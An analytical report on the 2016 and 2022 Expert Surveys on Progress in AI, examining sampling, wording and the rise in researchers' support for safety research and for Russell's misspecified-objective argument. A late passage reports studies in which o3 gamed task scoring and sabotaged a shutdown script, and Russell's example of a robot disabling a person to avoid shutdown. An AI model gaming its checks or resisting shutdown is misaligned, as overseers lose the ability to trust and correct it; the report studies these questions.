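# AI safety research and Stuart Russell's problem in the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

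## Who was surveyed and what they were asked about safety research

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring questionnaire in which machine learning researchers estimate how quickly AI will advance and how it will affect society. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it, and the group's lead researcher, Katja Grace, led the 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions. Most questions call for forecasts, such as when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI is the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

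In a few questions on safety, the 2022 survey had researchers say how much society should prioritize AI safety research, meaning research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI systems rather than making them more capable. They also assessed an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable system pursuing an imperfectly specified objective may do great harm. AI Impacts had put the same questions to researchers in 2016. The 2022 answers showed more concern, with 69% wanting safety research to have higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. How much we can conclude from these percentages depends on who answered and how they understood the question.

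### The 2016 survey and its repeat

Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, academics at Oxford and Yale. They wrote to people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted (21%) responded. The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016 and took about 12 minutes to complete.

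Six years later, the team contacted researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. It invited a random half of them, except those whose email addresses it could not find; the other half were assigned to a separate survey running at the same time. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), about 4,271 people were invited and 738 (17%) responded between 12 June and 3 August, some only partially. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a peer-reviewed report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, states that 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey.

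To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random subset of the questions, so each result is based on far fewer than 738 people. The question on prioritizing safety research (the "priority question") had 263 answers in 2022 and 167 in 2016. Because the subsets were random, the people who answered should resemble the full set of respondents, apart from sampling error. At 95% confidence, that error is up to about six percentage points either way for 263 answers and nearly eight for 167.

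Researchers who publish at NeurIPS and ICML represent machine learning fairly well, but not robotics or the cognitive sciences. About 82% of the respondents in 2016 worked in academia. In 2023 the team added four more publication venues and found that researchers from those venues held similar opinions, though the detailed comparison in Grace and colleagues covers forecast dates, not the safety questions.

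The team kept the questions the same because AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) had shown how easily wording changes answers. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become as likely as not, and their median answer was 40 years. Others estimated the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%, when consistency with the first group would have required 50%. When the researchers asked about occupations instead of tasks, the median date for an even chance moved from 40 years away to 90. If such changes can shift a forecast by decades, rewording a question about safety could easily produce a trend even if researchers hadn't changed their minds.

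This is also why the baseline is the 2016 survey rather than a more recent one. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, but they changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable. However, Markus Anderljung, a member of the 2019 team, pointed out in the comments on Grace (2022), the post announcing the new results, that people from the 2016 survey who returned in 2019 had received their old questions unchanged. Zach Stein-Perlman, who analysed data for AI Impacts, agreed that these respondents' answers were comparable.

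In 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had completed the 2016 survey to take part again (the recontacted group) and gave them the questions they had received before, so their answers can be compared over time. Stein-Perlman described the main 2022 sample as a mostly new set of people, so a difference between the 2016 and 2022 results may reflect newcomers to a fast-growing field as well as changes of mind among those already in it.

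### The priority question

The priority question has exactly the same text in the 2022 questionnaire and in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI). It first defines AI safety research as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. A clause in brackets adds that the research has to reduce risk beyond what progress in capabilities would achieve anyway. Work to make a medical model more accurate therefore does not count, even though it may well make the model safer.

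Four examples follow:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks from AI systems
- formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification
- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI

Respondents then choose how much society should prioritize this research, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The options are "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" and "much more".

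The scale has no fixed baseline, because respondents compared the amount of AI safety research they wanted with the amount they believed was being done, and the questionnaire gave no figure for current spending or staff. The field was larger in 2022 than in 2016, so a well-informed respondent who wanted the same absolute amount of research in both years should have moved towards "about the same". On that reading, a rise in "more" would understate the growth in support. But respondents may instead have thought of safety's share of all AI research, or may have heard more about safety by 2022 and become more aware of what was missing. The answer options don't distinguish between these possibilities.

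The definition is also broad. A researcher who wants to know why an image classifier fails and dismisses the risk of extinction can answer "much more", and so can someone whose only worry is extinction. The policy example hardly fits the definition, since it concerns benefits rather than risks. The breadth seems to matter, because Grace and colleagues report that 59% of respondents to another 2022 question attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers seem to want more safety research without sharing the public's fears. The priority question is best read as a measure of researchers' support for a wide range of research, and it is weak evidence of their views on existential risk in particular.

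The word "society" is also ambiguous. It includes governments, charities, companies and universities, and the question does not specify who should do the prioritizing or what should get lower priority as a result. A respondent can favour more public money for safety research without thinking that machine learning researchers should change what they work on, or intending to change anything personally. One of the questions about Russell's problem is stricter in this respect, because it asks respondents to compare work on that problem with work on other problems in AI.

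AI Impacts has tested one change to the wording. In 2023, a random half of those who received the priority question saw the four original examples, while the other half also saw a fifth, about methods to identify, measure and mitigate biases in AI models. If many researchers had been holding back because the list leaned towards speculative risks, the added example should have raised support. But among 1,329 respondents, the two versions differed by only about 3% of a standard deviation, well within chance (p = .564), and the team pooled the results. This suggests that small changes to the list have little effect, but it doesn't show what would happen if the question left out the existential risk example or mentioned a trade-off.

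The question comes in the sixth of seven parts, after one about the long-run impact of HLMI in which respondents assign a probability to outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This order could also plausibly lead some people to want more safety research. It was the same in 2016, so any such effect should be on the level of support in both years more than on the change between them.

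### Who answered and who did not

Five out of six people who received the 2022 invitation did not respond. If those who did were more worried about AI than the rest, the results exaggerate the field's concern, a distortion called participation bias.

A response rate of 17% is low enough that the bias could be substantial, though it does not show that the bias exists. The rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys with larger invitation lists tended to have lower rates. They also note that lower rates are common among scientists.

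The team's main precaution was to hide the topic, so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions about it. The 2016 invitation left out the survey's content and goals. Grace (2023), replying to a reader who asked about the 17% response rate, said the 2022 invitation was just as vague and did not mention artificial general intelligence, risk or timelines. The welcome page of the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire refers only to "a study of progress in artificial intelligence". The invitations did link to a Google Scholar page for the 2016 survey, but that page does not mention extinction.

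The other precaution against bias was payment, which the team hoped would attract people with no particular view to express. In 2016, every tenth person who completed the survey received $250. In 2022, the team offered most people $50 for about 15 minutes. Grace later doubted that the money had made a large difference to the response rate, in which case it probably did little to reduce bias either. But in a pilot for the 2023 survey, the team offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, and the group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. It is hard to know whether payment had a similar effect in 2022.

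For the 2016 survey, the team also used academic websites and other public sources to compare respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. Respondents had fewer citations (2,741 on average, against 4,528) and had started their doctorates more recently (8.6 years earlier, against 11.1). Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10.0% of non-respondents. All three differences are statistically significant. The two groups hardly differed in the regions where they had studied.

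In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues described the differences as small and ruled out a large bias from the characteristics they had measured. But a 40% gap in citations does not seem small. Their better argument is that neither citations nor seniority predicted when people expected HLMI, but they report no such test for the priority question. They also count 406 respondents in the comparison but 352 elsewhere in the paper, and do not explain the discrepancy.

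Anderljung raised a more specific worry in August 2022, in the same comments under Grace's post. The survey had displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) "fairly prominently". MIRI is a nonprofit best known for arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so its logo might well attract people who agree and put off people who don't. Anderljung asked whether there was a way to tell. Stein-Perlman replied that the team had no data on selection bias, and could not think of a good way to measure it. After a further comment proposed comparing the demographics of respondents and non-respondents, as the 2019 team had done, Stein-Perlman clarified that the difficulty was isolating the effect of the logo.

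Grace later offered some evidence on this point in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's method. The 2022 invitations carried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some carried none. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, and the differences between affiliations looked like noise. Grace concedes that this was "not a careful scientific experiment", because other parts of the invitation varied too.

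Even in a careful test, equal response rates would not rule out a difference in who responded. If the MIRI logo attracted some worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics, the rate would stay the same but the answers would change. Comparing the answers given under each logo would be more informative, but the FAQ reports only response rates.

Most of the other evidence in the FAQ comes from the 2023 survey. That year the team again looked up non-respondents and compared 589 of them with 369 respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people in industry were 61% as common. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Respondents who had thought little or very little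 about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

These checks are useful, and the last one is fairly strong evidence that enthusiasts did not create the headline extinction figure. But the team reports no equivalent comparison of respondents and non-respondents for 2022, and none of the checks measures how support for safety research varies with interest in the topic. People who are more interested do seem to worry more. In 2023, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal about social impacts put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. The methods were so similar that it seems reasonable to suppose the 2022 sample resembled the 2023 one, but this is an assumption.

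One part of the defence does not apply to the 2022 survey. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, which leaves almost no room for bias from people quitting once they saw the questions. In 2022 only 73% finished, and the priority question comes near the end. If none of the people who left early would have asked for more safety research, the 69% in favour would fall to about 50%, roughly the 2016 level. This worst case is implausible because long batches of forecasting questions come first, and people probably quit more often from boredom than from disagreement. If the people who left supported more safety research half as often as those who stayed, the figure would be about 60%.

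## Russell's argument and the three questions about it

The priority question lets respondents consider any risk. The other three safety questions concern a single argument, which AI Impacts quoted from Russell. He is a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. Many respondents probably already knew his name.

### The 2014 text and the survey's excerpt

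Russell wrote the passage in late 2014 for Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers comment on each other's ideas. It comes from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, his comment on *The Myth Of AI*, in which Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that the idea of machines taking over resembles a religious belief and distracts people from real problems. Russell opens with the physicist Leo Szilard's memory of demonstrating uranium fission in 1939. He then recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that nobody needs to prove AI will end in disaster, only to argue convincingly that the chance is more than infinitesimal.

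AI Impacts showed respondents an excerpt from the middle of this comment. The team added "with highly advanced AI" in square brackets and replaced one clause with an ellipsis. Russell had defined the quality of a decision as the expected utility of its outcome, and the omitted clause read "where the utility function is, presumably, specified by the human designer". MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* quotes the passage with the clause included, while AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* omits it, as the survey does.

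The missing clause makes little difference to the argument. If anything, cutting it removes a dated assumption, because nobody writes out a utility function for a large language model. The model's behaviour comes from training, and it may learn something other than what its designers meant to reward. The shortened text also covers that case, although its closing line about getting "exactly what you ask for" fits a written objective better.

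The text that followed the excerpt in the original probably matters more. Russell warned in the next sentence that a highly capable decision maker, connected to the internet and to most of our infrastructure, could have an irreversible impact on humanity. The worst outcome mentioned in the excerpt is a "highly undesirable" solution, so a respondent could agree with it without having a catastrophe in mind. Russell also gave a reason to start work early: even fairly unintelligent systems will need to respect human values if they operate around people. Respondents did not see that reason, though one of the questions was how valuable the work is today.

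### The argument step by step

Russell starts from the usual definition of a good decision in AI. For each possible action *a*, a system estimates the probability of every outcome *o*, multiplies it by the utility *U* of that outcome, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The system then takes the action with the highest total. A more capable system estimates the probabilities better and searches through more actions, but neither improvement changes *U*. In a second essay on Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

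The next claim is that *U* may not match what people value. Human values are hard to write down, partly because people are inconsistent and disagree with each other. This hardly matters in a game such as chess, where the rules define winning. Russell makes the point more firmly in his later *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he says that outside the laboratory we have very little chance of specifying our objectives completely and correctly.

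Russell next argues that the system has a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, even if its designers gave it no such goal and it has no fear of death. A robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so staying on raises the expected utility of almost any plan for fetching coffee. More money, energy or computing power would also help with most tasks. Russell credits Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with the more substantial arguments of this kind, and the idea is now usually called instrumental convergence.

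Finally, Russell explains why a small error in the objective might do great damage. If the objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables, a system that optimizes it will "often" set the rest to extreme values, and people may care about some of those.

### When optimization pushes variables to extremes

For example, suppose a system has 10 units of effort to split between speed *v* and safety *s*, so *v* + *s* = 10. Its designers score it on speed alone, but people value the square root of *v* times *s*.

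| Speed (*v*) | Safety (*s*) | System's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The system's score rises steadily down the table. The value to people at first rises too, then falls to zero when the system has maximized its score. A weak optimizer that gets from *v* = 1 to *v* = 5 looks like a success, so its designers would have little reason to suspect the objective, but a stronger system with the same objective produces the worst possible result.

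But the damage depends on the shared budget. If speed instead has its own 10 units, and safety has 5 that the system can't spend on speed, the system still chooses *v* = 10 but gains nothing by lowering *s*. People get √50, or about 7.1, which is better than any split of the shared budget. Leaving a variable out of the objective makes the system indifferent to it, and that indifference does harm only if changing the variable helps with something the system is scored on, or if the system disturbs it by accident.

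Russell's argument therefore depends heavily on the word "often". The variables could be linked by a budget or by a side effect, as when a faster factory produces more smoke. Such links are also more likely if the claim about resources is true, because a system that keeps acquiring energy, land or money will eventually compete with other uses of them.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out formal conditions for this kind of failure. In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, and they assume the following:

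- People value every attribute, so their true utility is continuous and strictly increases with each one.
- The system's objective strictly increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*.
- Resources are limited. A state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost function *C* strictly increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.

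Under these conditions, if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources for one that the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit if true utility falls towards minus infinity as a missing attribute approaches its minimum, whatever the values of the other attributes. In the speed and safety example, utility falls only to zero, so the loss is total but finite. If people's utility were log *v* + log *s* instead, it would have no lower limit. Both formulas rank every split of the 10 units in the same order, so whether a loss counts as unbounded depends on the utility scale as well as on what happens in the world.

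The assumption about costs is the most open to doubt. It implies that every attribute trades off against every other, but in reality improving one sometimes improves another. A system that maximizes a factory's output may have reason to keep the workers healthy, at least while it needs them. The theorem therefore shows that Russell's mechanism occurs under certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

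The paper also offers two remedies. The system can leave the missing attributes as they are while it improves the others, or people can keep revising the objective as they see the results. In the example, someone watching could stop the system at *v* = 5. But this works only if the system lets people change its objective or switch it off, and the self-preservation claim is a reason to doubt that it would.

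### Objections and replies

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun dispute the self-preservation claim. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was then chief AI scientist at Facebook. The article argues that evolution gave humans the drives to survive and dominate, and that machines have not evolved in that way, so intelligence alone should not make them want power.

This does not answer Russell, because his argument never assumes a survival instinct. In a public exchange on Facebook soon afterwards, Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can prevent this by disabling the person, its best plan for fetching the coffee includes disabling them.

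LeCun's answer in that exchange was better than the original objection. He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on. He added that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they would correct their mistakes as they went, as engineers do with other technologies. Russell's claim that "any" sufficiently capable system will protect itself does look too strong, since a system with a short, limited task has much less reason to. But each safeguard adds only one more variable to the objective, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model a single missing attribute is enough to cause trouble. The main disagreement left is whether people would notice a very capable system's mistakes while they could still correct them.

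Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts the argument's assumptions about intelligence. In *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* (2019), she argues against treating intelligence as a general ability to optimize that designers can attach to any goal, because human intelligence depends on common sense, values and social understanding. The idea of a machine that could outwit humanity but could not see that people would hate the result of its plan may be incoherent.

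The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it, as a con artist understands a victim's wishes. That answers the objection if capable AI systems do have goals separate from their knowledge, but Mitchell's doubt is partly about whether they will, and an analogy can't settle this. In his Edge essay, Russell accepts part of the objection. He observes that we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works, and says AI researchers should expect the same of machines instead of taking the utility function as given.

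Lanier had raised a different objection, that if cheap drones were killing people, it would not matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm controlled them. He thought the danger lay in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that society should control that part. This seems right for drones but works less well for a system that can send messages, spend money and hire people, because then almost everything is a possible actuator and nobody can guard them all.

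There is now some evidence from general-purpose AI systems, on which nobody could test such claims when Russell wrote. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the timing when it had to write a fast program. Asked whether this was what the user wanted, o3 said no ten times out of ten, which supports the reply to Mitchell. The evidence on self-preservation is weaker. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish its task, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that the resistance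 disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. This looks more like persistence with a task than a wish to survive, but Russell's argument requires only the persistence. The tests strongly support the claim about misspecified objectives. They support the claim about self-preservation only in some settings, and none shows harm on the scale Russell had in mind.

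### The importance, value and difficulty questions

After the excerpt, AI Impacts asked three multiple-choice questions, each with five possible answers.

| Question | What respondents judged | Answers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Whether the argument points at an important problem | Not a real problem; not important; moderately important; very important; among the most important in the field |
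| Value | How valuable it is to work on the problem today, compared with other AI problems | Much less; less; as valuable; more; much more |
| Difficulty | How hard the problem is, compared with other AI problems | Much easier; easier; as hard; harder; much harder |

The importance scale leans towards agreement because three of its five answers, including the middle one, begin with "Yes". A lukewarm respondent who picks the middle answer therefore counts as thinking the problem important, whereas the middle answer on the other two scales is neutral. For this reason, it makes sense to count the people who chose the top two importance answers rather than everyone who said yes.

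The 2016 wording is slightly uncertain. Grace and colleagues printed the fourth importance answer from the 2016 survey as "an important problem", without "very", though this may just be an abbreviation in a table. If respondents did see the milder wording, the 2022 answer was stronger, and any rise in the share choosing it would understate the change in opinion.

Researchers can consistently call a problem important but not especially valuable to work on. Importance depends on what is at stake, while the value of working on a problem also depends on whether more work would help and how many people are already doing it. The question also specifies "today", and someone who expects HLMI in 40 years may think that later researchers, with real systems to study, will make faster progress. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell answers that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will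 take as well as on when the danger arrives. If an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. But this reply works only if useful preparation is possible now, which a respondent may doubt.

The value question also requires a demanding comparison. To answer "more valuable", machine learning researchers, most of whom had chosen to work on something else, had to rank Russell's problem above other problems in AI, perhaps including their own. Grace and colleagues summarize the answers as showing how "urgent" researchers consider the problem, which reflects the word "today" in the question but omits this comparison.

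Respondents who answered "harder" could have rated the value of working on the problem now as high or low, since a hard problem may need an early start or may be so hard that work on it now would be wasted. Someone can also take the problem seriously without thinking it unusually hard. Russell writes in his Edge essay that aligning machines with human values is not easy in practice, but does not seem "intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works", so he might have chosen "as hard as other problems".

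Agreement with the excerpt is only modest evidence that researchers accept the whole argument. They read a well-known author's case without any of the objections, and people tend to agree more readily with a reasonable-sounding case when they don't hear the other side. The level of agreement is therefore probably higher than it would be after a debate. Like the order of the questions, this one-sidedness should affect the change since 2016 much less.

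The importance question also had respondents judge whether the argument "points at" a problem, not whether it is sound. A researcher who has seen a system exploit a badly designed reward could answer "very important" while rejecting the claim about self-preservation. Answers to other questions in 2023 suggest that this combination of views is common. In the survey's 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of the eleven listed traits that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. The results would be much easier to interpret if AI Impacts had asked about each step of Russell's argument separately.

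Grace and colleagues called what respondents were judging "the alignment problem" in their preprint, but in the 2025 journal version they call it Russell's description of a key concern. The newer label is more accurate, because "alignment" now covers several aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish making systems carry out tasks reliably, preventing them from worsening social problems such as discrimination, and preventing them from taking control from humans. A researcher could work on reliability or discrimination, call that work alignment, and still think Russell's argument is wrong.

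## How the answers changed between 2016 and 2022

Support for more safety research grew between 2016 and 2022, and researchers also rated Russell's problem as more important, more valuable to work on and harder. The table shows the percentage who chose each option, from the lowest ("much less", "not a real problem", "much less valuable", "much easier") to the highest. The 2022 figures and the 2016 row for priority come from AI Impacts, and the other 2016 rows come from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

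| Question | Year | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 2016 | 5 | 8 | 38 | 35 | 14 |
| Priority | 2022 | 2 | 9 | 20 | 35 | 33 |
| Importance | 2016 | 11 | 19 | 31 | 34 | 5 |
| Importance | 2022 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 37 | 21 |
| Value today | 2016 | 22 | 41 | 28 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Value today | 2022 | 10 | 30 | 33 | 19 | 8 |
| Difficulty | 2016 | 7 | 19 | 42 | 23 | 10 |
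| Difficulty | 2022 | 5 | 9 | 29 | 31 | 26 |

### How the distributions shifted

Between 2016 and 2022, the median answer to every question rose by one option. The median answer on how much priority safety research should have went from about the same as it had to more. For Russell's problem, the median answers went from moderately important to very important, from less valuable to work on than other problems to as valuable, and from about as hard as other problems to harder. A small shift in the answers on priority would have been enough to move the median, since 51% of the 2016 answers were "about the same" or lower.

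The share of respondents who wanted AI safety research prioritized "much more" rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022, while the share answering "more" stayed at 35%. The share answering "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%, and the share wanting less safety research hardly changed, going from 13% to 11%. People may have moved directly from "about the same" to "much more", or some may have moved from "about the same" to "more" while a similar number moved from "more" to "much more".

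The share of respondents choosing one of the top two importance options rose from 39% to 58%. Most of that gain was in the highest option, "among the most important problems in the field", whose share roughly quadrupled. The fourth option grew by only three points, so the uncertainty over its 2016 wording matters less. The share who rated the problem "harder" or "much harder" rose from 33% to 57%, with "much harder" gaining most.

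The value question had the lowest ratings in both years, but its ratings changed the most. If the five options are treated as equally spaced points from 1 to 5, the average rose by about 0.6 on value, 0.5 each on importance and difficulty, and 0.4 on priority. In 2016, 63% of respondents thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. AI Impacts nevertheless described the 2016 results as showing "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, which seems to overstate the support.

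Even in 2022, more respondents called the problem less valuable to work on (40%) than more valuable (27%), although two thirds wanted society to give safety research higher priority. The two questions involve different comparisons, but the gap suggests that much of the support for safety research is for work such as interpretability and verification, and that fewer researchers would want a large shift towards Russell's problem.

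### Why the published percentages differ

Published accounts put the share of respondents who wanted more safety research at 47%, 48% or 49% in 2016, and at 68% or 69% in 2022. Most of these differences are harmless, but one is unexplained.

A table in the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues gives 35% for "more" and 12% for "much more", which add up to 47%. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) used that total as the baseline in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, their report on the 2019 survey. The text of the 2017 paper gives 48%. Rounding can explain the difference, since 35.4% and 12.4%, for example, would appear in a table as 35% and 12% but add up to 47.8%.

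The 49% figure differs because it comes from another set of percentages for the same question in the same survey. From the lowest answer to the highest, the 2017 paper reports 5, 6, 41, 35 and 12 percent, while AI Impacts published 5, 8, 38, 35 and 14 percent in 2022. Rounding can't account for the difference between 41 and 38, and neither publication explains the change. With 167 answers, three percentage points is about five people, so a slightly different rule for which answers to include might be enough. AI Impacts mentions leaving out a few early respondents who may have seen a different version of another 2016 question. Something similar may have happened here, but that is a guess.

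For 2022, AI Impacts reported that 69% chose "more" or "much more", while the figure in the 2025 journal paper by Grace and colleagues is 68%. Rounding is enough to explain the difference. AI Impacts' rounded figures for the two options, 35% and 33%, add up to 68%. But if 93 of the 263 answers were "more" and 88 were "much more", the combined share would be 68.8%, which rounds to 69%.

Depending on which figures one picks, the rise is between 19 and 22 points. This matters much less than sampling error.

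### Whether chance could explain the rise

The sampling variance of a percentage is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share and *n* the number of answers (167 in 2016 and 263 in 2022), and for two independent samples the variances add up. Taking 49% and 69%:

- Difference: 0.69 − 0.49 = 0.20
- Standard error: √(0.49 × 0.51/167 + 0.69 × 0.31/263) ≈ 0.048
- 95% interval: 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.048, or about 0.11 to 0.29

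Using 68% for 2022 lowers both ends of the range by about a point, so a fair summary is a rise of roughly 10 to 29 points. The estimate is more than four standard errors from zero, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. However, the data are compatible with either a fairly modest rise or a very big one.

The calculation assumes that each year's answers are a random sample of the researchers who published at the two conferences. The random assignment of questions supports this assumption, but non-response undermines it. Participation bias of the same size in both years would roughly cancel out, so a false trend this large would require a big change in the bias. If support in the field had stayed at 49% and the 2016 respondents were typical, support for more safety research would have been only about 45% among the 83% who didn't respond in 2022, compared with 69% among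 those who did.

Some other answers also changed between 2016 and 2022, but others did not. One question described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over nearly all research and speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The share of respondents who gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct hardly changed, from 51% to 54%. The median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome stayed at 5%, though the mean rose from 9% to 14%. This pattern fits a specific change in views about safety somewhat better than it fits a more alarmed group of respondents, whose other answers should have moved too.

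The changes on Russell's problem are also unlikely to be due to chance. With about 52 answers in each year, the 95% interval for the rise in importance from 39% to 58% would exclude zero. For difficulty, just over 30 answers in each year would be enough. In 2016, 1.4% of respondents answered "much more valuable". Even if that was only one person, at least 69 people must have answered the question. If the same people received all three questions, as seems likely, the 2016 survey had enough answers on both importance and difficulty. The 2022 survey had about twice as many respondents overall.

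### New people or changed minds

Even if the rise is real, it could be due to newcomers as well as to people changing their minds. The recontacted group offers some evidence on how much each contributed. A reader of Grace (2022) asked how people who took part in both surveys had answered, and a member of the survey team replied in the comments that 59% of the whole recontacted group wanted more safety research.

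This is halfway between the 49% of 2016 and the 69% of 2022. If the group was typical in 2016, its support grew by about 10 points in six years, and changed minds would explain about half of the overall rise. The other half would reflect a changing field, seen in the differences between this group and the main 2022 sample, most of whom were new to the survey.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on how the people who took both surveys answered in 2016, which the team had not checked. People who agree to take a long survey twice may well be more interested in the subject than those who take it once. If 59% of them already wanted more safety research in 2016, they need not have changed their minds, and the rise would be due to newcomers. If only 40% did, their support grew by 19 points, nearly as much as the headline figure.

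The group is also small. Its members received the questions they had answered before, so at most 167 should have seen the priority question again. Even if all 167 had replied, the margin of error would be more than seven points either way. With 50 replies it would be about 14 points, which is too wide to distinguish 59% from 49% or 69%.

The comparison with the main sample also does not cleanly separate veteran researchers from newer ones. The 59% includes people who had not published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, whom the team left out of its main results. Some may have left research, or moved to jobs or topics where they publish elsewhere, and their views could differ for those reasons rather than because they entered the field earlier. Any veterans who were still publishing at the two conferences could also be in the main sample.

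Pairing each person's two answers would be much more informative, because it would test whether more people moved up the scale than down and remove the effect of stable differences between people. It still wouldn't show how the veterans who didn't respond again had changed. The 59% alone is weak evidence that both processes played a part, and it can't show how much each contributed.

### Whether the rise came before 2019

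Zhang and colleagues ran their survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, about halfway between the other two. They wrote to 3,030 researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority, almost exactly the 2022 figure. At face value, the whole rise happened between 2016 and 2019, and opinion then stayed level.

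But the question was different, because Zhang and colleagues had rewritten the definition of safety research after consulting AI safety researchers. The new definition was making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving" as the operator intends. Their three examples were interpretability, robustness to unusual or adversarial inputs, and ensuring that a system's behaviour matches what the operator really wants. They removed the references to long-term existential risk, formal verification and policy, as well as the contrast with research on capabilities.

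These changes probably made it easier to agree. Robustness is an ordinary topic in machine learning, and few people would object to more trustworthy systems. The question also listed the technology industry, academia and governments as examples of who might do the prioritizing, while the 2016 version had only "society". However, respondents in 2019 could answer "I don't know", which was not an option in the other surveys. If the 68% is a share of everyone who saw the question, including those who chose that answer, it slightly understates support compared with the other surveys. Zhang and colleagues described the result as significant growth since 2016 but warned that the different definitions might be responsible.

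At least some of the increase probably came before 2019, but the data can't show whether most of it did. A steady rise from 49% in mid-2016 to 69% in mid-2022 would have reached about 60% by the time of the 2019 survey. The results would fit this if the new wording added eight points. For none of the rise to have come before 2019, the new wording would have to add nearly 20 points. Eight points seems quite possible, given how strongly wording affects the forecasts in these surveys. Twenty seems less likely, particularly because adding an example about bias to the priority question in 2023 made no detectable difference, though that was a much smaller change than a new definition.

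Answers to the original question from the same people in both 2016 and 2019 would be better evidence on timing. Zhang and colleagues included people from the 2016 survey in their sample, but they broke down the priority answers by region, country and workplace, not by whether someone had taken the earlier survey.

### What happened after 2022

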